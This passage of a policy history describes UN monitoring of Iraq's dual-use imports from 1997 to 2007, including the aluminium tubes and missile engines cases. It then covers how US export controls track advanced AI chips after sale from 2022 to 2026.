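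In April 1998 UNSCOM reported that foreign suppliers' governments had generally cooperated well, but that many still did not understand what they had to report or for which goods (United Nations, *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission*, 1998). This weakened the comparison of the two reports, because a missing supplier report might mean only that an official had misread the list. Some governments had also still not answered UNSCOM's questions about past sales, including members of the Security Council that UNSCOM knew had the information.

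### Too many items for the inspectors available

UNSCOM's most important finding about the design, reported to the Security Council in October 1997, was that monitoring everything on the 1995 lists might in future need much greater resources than it had. Its staff were managing because little was changing in Iraq while sanctions lasted. If the Council eased sanctions, the volume of listed goods would rise substantially. UNSCOM was already struggling to find qualified inspectors for some of its groups.

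Six months later, after three years of monitoring and eighteen months of full notifications, it concluded more firmly that it could not put parts of the original concept into practice without a very large increase in resources. It added that the system had to be workable to be credible.

The export/import group made about 130 inspections in the six months to October 1997, by which time the Joint Unit had received only some 75 notifications in total. The group also inspected border posts and studied Iraq's import procedures, so not every inspection was a check on a shipment. But inspectors had to keep returning to each reported item for years, and the stock of equipment under monitoring kept growing.

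UNSCOM had an interest in asking for more staff, but it had little reason to exaggerate its admission that its own plan did not work as written. It had begun to review the lists to concentrate on what mattered most, which was necessary but risky. The biological list, for example, covered many thousands of pieces of equipment in Iraq, most of them in ordinary laboratories and clinics, where weapons work was very unlikely. A shorter list would let inspectors spend more time at the few dangerous plants, but Iraq could then legally buy and move the removed items without telling anyone.

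Choosing the right items also depended on a full history of the weapons programmes, which UNSCOM still lacked. Iraq wanted to settle the remaining questions about that history through monitoring, so monitoring and establishing the history each depended on the other.

### The nuclear file and Iraq's case

Iraq set out its argument most fully in *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), a paper by its National Monitoring Directorate that covered only the nuclear programme. The paper counted 34 IAEA inspection teams and 573 inspections between May 1991 and July 1997, not including monitoring. It also counted more than 1,000 IAEA monitoring inspections since August 1994, most without notice, and none of these had found forbidden equipment, materials or activities. Twice a year, Iraq was declaring how it used nearly 160 nuclear-related sites. War, the IAEA and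 Iraq itself had destroyed the old programme's facilities.

Iraq concluded that the IAEA was inventing reasons not to report that Iraq had complied. According to the paper, Iraq delivered its full account of the programme in September 1996 and heard nothing for four months. The IAEA then sent 71 questions shortly before the Council's six-monthly review in April 1997. Iraq answered in February, but the IAEA told the Council that it was still studying the reply. That summer Iraq sent 27 letters in under two months, mostly on points it considered minor. It complained that the IAEA had set an almost impossible deadline and suspected that the dates were deliberate. Iraq proposed that the IAEA report compliance first and clear up any remaining details through routine monitoring.

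This was a serious argument in the nuclear field. The paper quotes the head of the IAEA saying in June 1997 that his agency had reached "a point of diminishing returns" in learning about the old programme. The IAEA still wanted a chapter summarising what Iraq could do when the programme ended, the kind of history that monitors relied on. Iraq refused because the answer would be speculative and would start new disputes.

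The same argument did not work for biology. In September 1997 Iraq gave UNSCOM a new account of its biological weapons programme, which UNSCOM and an international panel of experts rejected as not credible. UNSCOM also noted that obstruction by the Directorate weakened the case for leaving open questions to monitoring. Inspectors could accept routine visits in place of a full history only if the visits were dependable, and Iraq was making them less so.

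Iraq's wider complaint, it said, was that Americans dominated UNSCOM, both under Ekéus and under Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who succeeded him in July 1997. In a letter of 29 October 1997, reproduced in United Nations (1997), Iraq asked UNSCOM to replace its American U-2 aircraft with one from a neutral country. It also wanted all the permanent members of the Council to share the leading posts in New York and Baghdad and the work of drawing technical conclusions. UNSCOM replied to such criticism that it chose experts for their competence. But few countries had experts in weapons production, so this policy did tend to favour the states that Iraq distrusted.

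### Three weeks without inspectors

The letter began the longest interruption in monitoring since it became operational. The dispute was mainly about a different part of UNSCOM's work, its search since 1996 for hidden weapons, documents and the people who protected them. The search led its teams to sites used by Saddam Hussein's guards and intelligence services. Iraq closed several of these sites to the teams in 1997, and the Council condemned it. Iraq then announced that it would admit no more Americans to UNSCOM's activities from 30 October and that those in the country had to leave within a week.

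The ban stopped the resident monitors as well. On 3 November Iraqi officials told a missile team that it could work without its American members, but UNSCOM refused to let Iraq choose its inspectors. Two days later Butler reported that Iraq had moved significant pieces of dual-use equipment out of the cameras' view and that someone had tampered with the cameras. Iraq's foreign minister admitted the next day that Iraq had removed monitored items. On 7 November Iraq turned back a team that had come only to change the cassettes in the chemical air samplers.

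On 13 November Iraq ordered the Americans to leave immediately and refused to let them wait for a flight the next day, so eight inspectors drove to Jordan overnight. UNSCOM and the IAEA withdrew nearly everyone else on the 14th. Russia led the diplomacy that persuaded Iraq to invite all the inspectors back on 20 November.

The two bodies then had to find out what had happened in their absence. The IAEA made more than 40 inspections in the first two weeks to restore the basis for its monitoring. On 4 December it announced that Iraq was highly unlikely to have done forbidden nuclear work or diverted relevant equipment during the 23 days without IAEA inspectors (IAEA 1997).

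UNSCOM had more trouble. When it asked Iraq where the missing items had gone, Iraq answered that this information was "not necessary". At one site inspectors found the cameras' power cables cut, which the Directorate blamed on a psychopath. After several inspections, Butler reported in January 1998 that UNSCOM had found no direct evidence of prohibited use. This assurance was reasonably weaker than the IAEA's, because three weeks was too short to rebuild a uranium enrichment programme but long enough to run a fermenter several times and wash it out.

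During the interruption, supplier governments could still send notifications to New York, because their duty to report did not depend on Iraq, but no inspectors were at the border or the plants to check the goods.

### The end of inspections, 1998

Iraq stopped a search team again in January 1998, objecting to the nationalities of its members. It also refused access to what it called presidential sites. In February, as the United States prepared to attack, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and signed an agreement that let inspectors, accompanied by senior diplomats, into eight of these sites. The visits went well in March and April, and Iraq opened the Ministry of Defence to another team.

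The agreement lasted less than six months. Without more evidence, Butler would not tell the Council that Iraq had disarmed, and Aziz insisted that Iraq had nothing further to give. On 5 August Iraq ended its cooperation with searches and other disarmament work. It still allowed monitoring at sites that were already being monitored, which was consistent with its earlier proposal on the nuclear file. On 31 October it stopped UNSCOM's monitoring too, but let the IAEA continue. It gave way in mid-November under threat of air strikes, and inspectors returned a few days later.

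On 15 December Butler reported that Iraq had not given the full cooperation it had promised. It had withheld documents and blocked a search of a ruling-party office. He also acknowledged that Iraq had cooperated with most inspections at monitored sites. The IAEA reported that Iraq had given it the cooperation it needed. UNSCOM and the IAEA withdrew their staff on 16 December, and American and British forces began four days of air strikes that night. Their targets included parts of the missile industry that UNSCOM had been monitoring, and Iraq did not let UNSCOM return after the strikes.

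Monitoring therefore ended even though it was the part of the inspections that Iraq obstructed least. It shared a chairman, a headquarters and an air service with the searches for hidden weapons, and Iraq could put pressure on the Council only by denying inspectors access. The Council could have separated the two tasks, as Iraq's August decision briefly did. UNSCOM had a good reason to keep them together, because monitors who could not look for hidden sites would have seen only what Iraq chose to show them.

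### The intelligence reports and the trade files

For years, Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying. In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had obtained information from UNSCOM's eavesdropping on Iraqi security forces. UNSCOM had eavesdropped to learn how Iraq moved hidden material. But the units that hid the material also protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were valuable to the United States, which wanted to overthrow him.

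In March the Washington Post published a more serious allegation. It reported that American intelligence had secretly used the equipment of the UN's remote monitoring system, which sent camera pictures to Baghdad, to intercept Iraqi military communications for about three years. According to the report, UNSCOM did not know.

Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for any country and said it had accepted governments' help only for disarmament. The American government said it had supported UNSCOM's efforts to overcome Iraqi concealment, but denied working with UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi government. Annan's office said it had no evidence for the January reports, but that the charges would damage UN disarmament work if true. The denials do not fully answer the March report, since Butler could not vouch for something a government had hidden from him.

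These reports concerned intercepted communications and did not allege that anyone had leaked the export/import files. By April 1997 UNSCOM had set up secure arrangements for the commercial information and obtained extra rooms next to its New York offices. Those arrangements could keep outsiders out, but UNSCOM depended on governments for its specialists, and a member state had supplied the Joint Unit's database. A company that reported a sale had to trust that no analyst on loan would tell his own government about its customers, and that the software did only what the supplier had said. If American engineers could conceal a second use for a camera link, a French or Russian exporter had some reason to wonder whether the database had one too.

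UNSCOM could not avoid the risk by refusing help from intelligence services, because foreign governments had supplied much of its best information about Iraq's covert purchases. In March 1999 a Security Council panel of experts chaired by the Brazilian ambassador, Celso Amorim, recommended that inspectors receive information from intelligence services but give them none in return, apart from the discussion needed to clarify what they had received. The rule would have protected exporters' data as well as Iraq's secrets, provided the inspectors knew about every channel through which information could leave.

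## Trade controls without inspectors, and what was learned later, 1999 to 2007

After the air strikes of December 1998, UN weapons inspectors stayed out of Iraq for almost four years. The IAEA made a yearly check of declared nuclear material under Iraq's ordinary treaty obligations, but nobody monitored the vaccine plants, chemical works or missile factories. Iraq kept buying goods under the oil-for-food programme, and supplier governments kept notifying the Joint Unit of dual-use sales.

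UNMOVIC's *Sixth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001) records that Iraq had sent no notifications since the end of 1998, nor the half-yearly declarations it owed under Resolution 715. The Joint Unit therefore had only the suppliers' reports of each shipment, with no Iraqi reports to check them against. It used the suppliers' reports to list items that inspectors would one day have to look for in Iraq, according to UNMOVIC's *Seventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001). For a pump or a fermenter, this might only delay the check, but growth medium and chemicals get used up, and an inspector arriving three years late would have little to go on except Iraqi paperwork.

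### The Amorim panel

In January 1999 the Security Council set up a panel under Celso Amorim to advise it on restarting disarmament and monitoring. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so it was not an outside review. In the UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999), the panel was nonetheless fairly sceptical about what more searching could achieve. It found that inspectors had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's forbidden programmes, and it heard that the remaining investigations might have reached an impasse. It concluded that some uncertainty was unavoidable and that how much to accept was a political decision.

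The panel was most worried about biology, because Iraq had the knowledge and the ordinary equipment to make agents quickly and in volume.

The panel mainly proposed merging the search for old weapons with the monitoring of industry. UNSCOM had counted on first getting a full account from Iraq of its past weapons programs. The panel suggested planning without one and assuming that Iraq had the expertise to misuse any relevant material it still had or could get. Inspectors would look for remnants of the old programs and for new work on the same visits, with more staff and more frequent inspections of military sites. The panel thought this needed no new legal powers.

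Under that assumption, imports mattered more. The panel called the export/import mechanism a "critical component" and wanted it to rely more on information from suppliers, especially if trade with Iraq grew. It also wanted the 1995 lists revised and noted that they were already more comprehensive than those of the Australia Group or the Missile Technology Control Regime.

The reinforced system's weakness was that it needed Iraq's consent. It would be more intrusive than the one Iraq was refusing to let back in, and the panel could not say how to make Iraq accept it. The panel warned that each month without inspectors would make it harder to re-establish what equipment Iraq had and where.

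### Resolution 1284 and UNMOVIC

In December 1999 the Council adopted Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. According to the Washington Institute's *From UNSCOM to UNMOVIC* (2000), the Council would suspend the sanctions if Iraq cooperated well for 120 days. The resolution also removed the ceiling on Iraq's oil exports. France, Russia and China abstained.

Iraq refused to admit the new body and said it had already met its disarmament obligations. It had little reason to hurry, because the terms let it sell unlimited oil whether or not it let anyone in, and the abstentions suggested that three permanent members would not press it very hard.

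The UN designed UNMOVIC to address complaints about American influence and spying. Under the *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000), the UN would employ and pay most of the staff, who could not take instructions from any government. Much of UNSCOM's experience was lost, however, because about two thirds of its professional staff had already left. Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer who had headed the IAEA until 1997, became Executive Chairman. By November 2001 he had 46 professional staff at headquarters and 180 trained experts on call, none of whom could go to Iraq.

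UNMOVIC prepared for inspections by revising the dual-use lists, buying commercial satellite images, and scanning UNSCOM's archive of more than a million documents. The revised lists took effect in July 2001. Blix told the Council that images and published sources could not replace inspection. His spokesman, Ewan Buchanan, gave Radio Free Europe's McMahon (2001) a practical reason: UNMOVIC knew where each fermenter had stood in 1998, and one of its first jobs on returning would be to find them again. UNSCOM's cameras and sensors were mostly obsolete by then, and replacing them would take months.

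### Contracts on hold

With no inspectors in the factories, control of dual-use goods depended more on the embargo. Any member of the 661 Committee could stop an oil-for-food contract by placing a hold on it. Members usually did so because they feared the goods could be put to military use, and the United States placed most of the holds. The members had no agreed list of goods that justified a hold.

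At the end of June 2002, 2,202 applications worth over $5.4 billion were on hold, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to paragraphs 7 and 8* (2002). The Secretary-General attributed Iraqi hospitals' shortages of reagents and of drugs given before anaesthesia to committee members' dual-use concerns. He said these concerns were also part of the reason some cancer drugs were scarce, but he also blamed the Iraqi government for budgeting too little and ordering too few medicines.

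The United States and Britain wanted to let most civilian goods through and concentrate on those with military uses. In November 2001 the Council approved a draft Goods Review List, which included items such as advanced telecommunications equipment and night-vision systems (United Nations (2001)). On 14 May 2002 it adopted a revised list and a new procedure in Resolution 1409.

A supplier's government now sent the application to the Office of the Iraq Programme, the UN department that ran oil-for-food. UNMOVIC and IAEA experts then compared the goods with the list. If they found no listed item, the Office approved the contract without asking the committee, so a diplomat on the committee could no longer block it. If they found one, the supplier's government learned its options, and the committee could still allow the sale, with a check on how the buyer used the goods.

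UNMOVIC's *Ninth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002) explains that the list went beyond goods with uses in chemical, biological, nuclear or missile work, so UNMOVIC had to hire more analysts. The work began in mid-July, with contracts passing between New York and Vienna over a new secure data link (UNMOVIC's *Tenth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002)). The experts also went back through the old holds, with these results by 31 October:

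| Applications previously on hold | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| On hold when the review began | 2,202 | over $5.4 billion |
| Reassessed by UNMOVIC and the IAEA | 1,847 | $4.69 billion |
| No listed item found, contract approved | 760 | just over $1 billion |
| More information needed | 1,006 | over $3.33 billion |
| Listed item found | 83 | not given separately |

The experts found a listed item in only about one in twenty of the reassessed contracts. For more than half, they could not tell from the papers what the supplier was selling. Some of those contracts might have contained listed goods, so the low figure does not prove that the holds were baseless. But it suggests that many contracts were held because they lacked a technical description, rather than because anyone had identified a danger.

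Of all the applications reviewed, old and new, 108 contained listed items. Most of the items were heavy vehicles, but the experts also found veterinary vaccines, corrosion-resistant pumps and respirators. The committee approved a fast-track list of 5,888 ordinary items that needed no expert review. By January 2003 the UN Office of the Iraq Programme had approved 3,456 contracts, 999 of which had been on hold.

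At the end of December 2002 the Council amended the list again. It restricted large doses of atropine, a medicine that also protects soldiers against nerve agents, and gave the Secretary-General sixty days to work out normal rates of consumption for use in the procedure (UN Security Council's *S/RES/1454 (2002)* (2002)). UNSCOM had applied the same reasoning to growth medium in 1995, and the Council now made it a rule for screening orders in advance.

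The screening had two gaps. Civilian goods that Iraq bought outside the oil-for-food programme still went only to the committee, without expert review. More seriously, the experts could examine only the contracts that governments submitted. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (October 2002) correctly stated that Iraq was negotiating to buy dual-use goods outside UN controls, and that the UN lacked the staff to check goods at the border or monitor them inside the country. The paper also wrongly stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

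### The inspectors return

On 16 September 2002, under the threat of an American attack, Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors without conditions. Two weeks later, in Vienna, it handed over all its overdue half-yearly declarations. Resolution 1441 of 8 November gave the inspectors stronger powers and required a full declaration of Iraq's weapons programmes within 30 days. A first team of eleven UNMOVIC experts landed on 25 November, and inspections began two days later, as UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002) had announced.

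Inspectors had far better access than in the 1990s. Cortright, Millar and colleagues (2003), in *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq*, counted more than 350 inspections in the first two months, including visits to presidential palaces, with no obstruction and no forbidden weapons found. They concluded that the inspections were already assuring Iraq's disarmament. They were right about the weapons, but the evidence available in January 2003 could not establish this. Iraq's 12,000-page declaration mostly repeated old material, so the questions left from 1998 remained open.

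UNMOVIC was more careful. In February it described the disarmament results as "very limited so far" (UNMOVIC's *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003)). Its teams had found missile engines that no government had reported and a small number of empty rocket warheads designed for chemical agents.

### The missile engines

Iraq's December 2002 declaration acknowledged that it had imported missile engines, and UNMOVIC's inspectors then went to see them. Blix told the Council on 27 January 2003 that Iraq had imported 380 engines over the previous few years, and that other missile-related imports had continued into December 2002, after the inspectors had returned. The engines came from the Volga anti-aircraft missile, a type Iraq had secretly converted before 1995 to hit ground targets. American investigators later traced many of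 the engines to a trading company in Poland and found that they had travelled through Syria.

Iraq said it wanted the engines for the Al Samoud 2, a missile it considered legal. Test flights had reached 183 kilometres, beyond the 150-kilometre limit, but Iraq argued that the test missiles had flown without their full load and that an operational one would stay within it.

UNMOVIC pointed to two earlier instructions. In 1994 UNSCOM had told Iraq to keep the diameter of such missiles below 600 millimetres, and the Al Samoud 2 measured 760. The diameter mattered because a wider body holds more fuel. In 1997 UNSCOM had also forbidden Iraq to use engines from certain anti-aircraft missiles in ballistic missiles. In February 2003 a panel of outside experts calculated from Iraq's own data that both versions of the Al Samoud 2 could fly more than 150 kilometres. Blix told the Council that the missile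 was therefore forbidden, as was any engine configured for it. Iraq objected but began destroying the missiles on 1 March, and had scrapped about 70 by the time the inspectors left on 18 March.

The import of 380 bulky missile engines was the clearest failure of trade reporting in the whole period. Neither Iraq nor an exporting government reported them, and the Goods Review List could not catch them because no seller applied for approval. Iraq acknowledged the imports only in December 2002, after inspectors had returned. The missiles were easier to deal with by then, because inspectors could see the engines at the factory, ask what they were for, and measure the missiles built with them.

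### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy from a supplier in Hong Kong. Jordan seized a shipment that summer. The tubes were 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed, which requires strong, light, precisely made rotor tubes. Nuclear export rules therefore cover some tubes of this alloy.

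CIA analysts concluded that Iraq was restarting its nuclear weapons programme. They argued that the tubes' alloy was stronger and more expensive than a simple rocket needed, that Iraq's specifications were stricter than those for comparable American rockets, and that Iraq was buying secretly through intermediaries. They also thought the tubes resembled a 1950s centrifuge design.

Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes were too narrow, too heavy and too long to make good rotors, and their walls were about three times as thick as they should be. Later orders specified a surface coating that a centrifuge builder would have had to remove. Iraq also had an obvious use for such tubes in an 81-millimetre rocket it had been making since the 1980s. In 1996, IAEA inspectors had examined some 66,000 tubes with exactly the same dimensions at the rocket factory.

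The American intelligence estimate of October 2002 adopted the CIA's view and recorded the dissent of the Energy and State Departments. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the tubes to the Security Council on 5 February 2003 and acknowledged that experts differed about them.

By then IAEA inspectors had returned to the rocket factory, where they found thousands of finished rockets made from the same kind of tube. They took samples, interviewed engineers, and collected designs, purchase records and minutes of committee meetings. The specifications were strict because Iraqi engineers had copied an imported rocket by measuring a few examples, and when the copies performed badly, successive committees tightened the tolerances instead of redesigning the weapon. The coating was meant to prevent corrosion in storage. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Council that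 the tubes were not likely to have been for centrifuges, and that it was highly unlikely Iraq could have managed the redesign needed to use them in one. After the invasion, American investigators also concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

The CIA's point about secrecy was weaker than it looked. The embargo left Iraq no lawful way to buy tubes even for an ordinary rocket, so it would have hidden the order whatever it was for. A purchase record could show the tubes' alloy, size and number, but these fit both theories, which differed in what would be found at the factory.

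The Energy Department's analysts also got this right without going to Iraq, helped by what inspectors had recorded in 1996. The evidence inspectors gathered in Iraq did not settle the matter politically, and the United States and its allies invaded on 20 March, thirteen days after ElBaradei spoke.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States and its allies sent the Iraq Survey Group, more than a thousand specialists and support staff, to search for the weapons. Its final leader was Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM who had also sat on the Amorim panel. The group's main report, dated 30 September 2004, concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles and that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. It also concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year and had not resumed production. Iraq appeared to have destroyed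 its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992.

The Group had to work with looted sites and burned files, and many of its witnesses were prisoners who had reasons to give self-serving accounts. But its finding that the weapons did not exist is hard to dismiss, because a government that had gone to war over them had no interest in reaching that conclusion.

Many of the gaps that had kept inspectors suspicious for years therefore arose because Iraq had destroyed material secretly and recorded it badly. According to the Group, Iraqi staff had emptied anthrax onto the ground near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and were later afraid to admit where. UNSCOM's material balances had correctly shown that Iraq was lying, but by 2002 governments were treating unexplained quantities almost as if they were existing stocks.

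The Group's findings on procurement were much less reassuring. It estimated that Iraq earned about $11 billion outside UN control between 1990 and 2003, mainly by selling oil to its neighbours under private trade agreements. The military industries' budget rose about fortyfold between 1996 and 2002. Iraq bought through front companies, sent goods overland through Syria and Jordan with false cargo papers, and bribed officials to keep customs away. Most of these purchases were for conventional arms and missiles. The Group found no evidence that Iraq had used them to restart chemical, biological or nuclear weapons work, but judged that Saddam wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended.

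### Whether the system worked

Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons in 2003. Several factors had kept it from having them, and only some of those factors' effects can be separated.

The undeclared stockpiles were destroyed in 1991 and 1992, mostly by Iraq itself, in response to first inspections that were more thorough than it had expected. UNSCOM's monitoring system did not exist until 1994, and notifications began in 1996, so neither caused this destruction. The inspectors' own contribution is clearer for the factories. They dismantled the chemical weapons complex at Muthanna and destroyed Al Hakam in 1996. The Group judged that after Al Hakam's destruction, Iraq gave up hope of obtaining advanced biological weapons quickly. Import records contributed to this outcome by helping to force Iraq's admission about Al Hakam.

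The effects of sanctions and inspections from 1991 to 1998 cannot be separated. The Group thought Iraq refrained from making chemical weapons because it wanted the sanctions lifted and feared attack if anyone discovered new weapons. Both motives depended on the chance that someone would discover such weapons. Iraq put up with the inspectors mainly to end the sanctions, and had there been none, it would probably have shut the inspectors out sooner. Without inspectors, it would have had little reason to do more than wait for the sanctions to collapse.

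The years from 1999 to 2002 come closest to a test of sanctions without inspection, and the results differed by weapon. Iraq did not return to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, even though it had more money each year. But it was allowed a short-range missile industry and already had the people and tools, and there it imported engines and exceeded the range limit. The period is still a poor test, because Iraq's weapons capacity had been shrinking for eight years before the inspectors left, and Iraq knew they might come back.

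The effect of trade reporting is the hardest to isolate, because the embargo was in force the whole time the export/import mechanism operated and the committee had usually seen the same contracts. The mechanism never operated under the open trade its drafters designed it for. It gave UNSCOM early notice of goods that honest sellers declared, some of which might otherwise have gone missing. The gyroscopes predated the mechanism, but the engines and tubes came after it began, and no notification revealed them.

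Backed by the embargo and the threat of force, the system kept Iraq from rebuilding its most dangerous weapons, though it was less effective on missiles. It failed to give other governments confidence in that result. UNSCOM's monitors could report a good deal about the sites they visited, much less about places they had never seen, and nothing current after 1998. In the tubes case, intelligence agencies filled that gap with a theory about why Iraq had bought them. Better notifications would not have prevented that, but an IAEA office that had stayed in Baghdad could have explained the tubes in 2001, a year before they became an argument for war.

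### Resolution 1762

In May 2003 the Security Council lifted the embargo on everything except arms. UNMOVIC kept its mandate but never returned to Iraq. It followed events there through satellite images, which showed looters stripping sites it had once monitored. In 2004 its inspectors found Volga-type engines from Iraq in scrapyards in Rotterdam and Jordan, and process equipment in Jordan that still carried UN tags. UNMOVIC could identify the equipment from the tags, but it had no inspectors in Iraq to notice the equipment leaving.

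On 29 June 2007 the Council adopted Resolution 1762, which ended the mandates of UNMOVIC and the IAEA under the Iraq resolutions, and with them what was left of ongoing monitoring and the export/import mechanism. Fourteen members voted in favour, and Russia abstained because the inspectors had never been allowed to finish their work and certify that Iraq was free of banned weapons. The Council also told the Secretary-General to keep the sensitive parts of UNMOVIC's archive under strict control, including information that governments had given in confidence.

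## How exported AI chips are followed after sale, 2022 to 2026

No international body receives data on AI chip shipments, as the Joint Unit did for goods bound for Iraq, or inspects data centres, the buildings where companies run thousands of chips together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of the technical options, found that proposals for such a body are still ideas or in early talks.

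Most existing tracking is American. US companies design most of these AI chips, and US law still applies to a chip abroad, even after a foreign firm has built it into its own server. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, issues the licences and investigates breaches.

### The rules since October 2022

BIS released its first controls on advanced chips and computers containing them on 7 October 2022, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), and tightened them a year later. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the data centre is elsewhere. By the autumn of 2026, sellers also needed licences for shipments to about 40 countries, according to The Legal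 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers with different limits. Data centre operators that passed a review could have bought chips under a standing approval. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration took eighteen months to issue a replacement. In the meantime, sellers could ship to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence unless the buyer belonged to a Chinese or other restricted group.

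Sales to China itself became easier for a time. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began to review such sales case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers, and that buyers had to screen their own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the importer paid a 25 per cent tariff on them. A Taiwanese company makes the H200, so without the testing requirement many of the chips might never have entered the United States. Bringing them through the country gave officials a record of the goods before they left for China, and the volume limit required a running total of shipments.

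China's import restrictions, meant to reduce its dependence on American technology, turned out to be the larger obstacle to H200 sales. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July, although Washington was licensing more buyers. By November about 600,000 H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from the H200's product generation in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said that it had stopped shipping these products to China, without explaining why.

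BIS published the replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. The new rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where sellers need a licence unless the deal involves only preapproved entities. For these preapproved deals, one review of the parties seems to replace a review of each shipment.

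The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies rent. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover selling computing power over a network, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips in a third country that sellers could not ship to them in China without a licence. Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or the other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the output of about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

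This part of the rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier urged Congress to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power.

Importing countries have also started to ask for information. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia carries this out, investigators could compare its records with the exporter's, provided the two governments share them. Power use is also useful to know because a large group of chips draws a lot of electricity, but Ansari notes that a meter cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

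| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip controls of 2022 and 2023 | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Never enforced, formally withdrawn on 19 November 2026 |
| Case-by-case licences for H200 sales to China (January 2026) | No shipments by Nvidia since its November announcement |
| Licences for five more countries and the UAE | In force, with public comments open until January 2027 |
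| Control on data centres serving Chinese companies | In force; operators already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence |
| Malaysian disclosure duty | Announced |
| Chip Security Act, on location checks | Cleared for the final defence bill, not yet law |

### One order, from classification to resale

Suppose that in December 2026 a Malaysian data centre operator orders several hundred AI servers from a foreign manufacturer.

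The manufacturer first classifies the goods. BIS's control list has one entry for chips above certain performance levels and another for computers that contain them. Performance specifications are published, so chips are easier to classify than Iraq's fermenters were.

BIS then considers each licence application on its merits, including how well Malaysia's own export controls work. The licence file identifies the buyer, the goods and their destination. BIS will often have no such file for chips that reached Malaysia before 19 November, because the seller didn't need a licence.

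If the operator or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, the seller can report the sale instead of getting a licence. These reports are due on the first business day of the following month. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), they give the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any further end-users, the classification, product name, performance and quantity, and the date. The Joint Unit's forms collected similar information, but these reports go to one government after the sale, and no second party files a matching one.

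The buyer also has to say what it will do with the servers. In practice the seller asks for a written statement of the end user and end use, and now also for evidence of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use. The seller has to keep its records for at least five years. As a result, much of the information about a chip's final use is in the seller's files, which BIS sees only if it asks for them.

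Shipping papers record the consignee, the quantity and the route. After delivery, a US official may visit the data centre to check that the servers are there.

Less is known about chips after they are resold. If the Malaysian operator sells half its servers to another Malaysian company, it needs a new licence, because the rule covers transfers within the country as well as exports. It also needs permission if it starts renting more than the threshold amount of computing power to Chinese customers, and the original seller has to warn it of this. But BIS learns of a resale or a change of customers only if the operator applies, an official visits, or somebody reports it. The chipmaker may know even less, since it often sells to server manufacturers rather than to the companies that use the servers.

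### How many checks BIS makes

The visits are called end-use checks. An audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general, OIG (2026), divides them into pre-licence checks, made before a sale, and post-shipment verifications, made after delivery. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Of these, 54 were pre-licence checks and 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. Export control officers posted at US embassies and consulates made about 88 per cent of all the checks.

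According to the findings of a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki, there were 11 of these officers in 2025. Some covered several countries, and dozens of countries had none. If that number held all year, each officer made an average of nearly 150 checks, or about three a week, on top of travel and other work. The same findings list more than 45,000 licence applications in 2024, worth over $500 billion. The checks and applications cover every kind of controlled goods, so AI chips account for only some of the checks.

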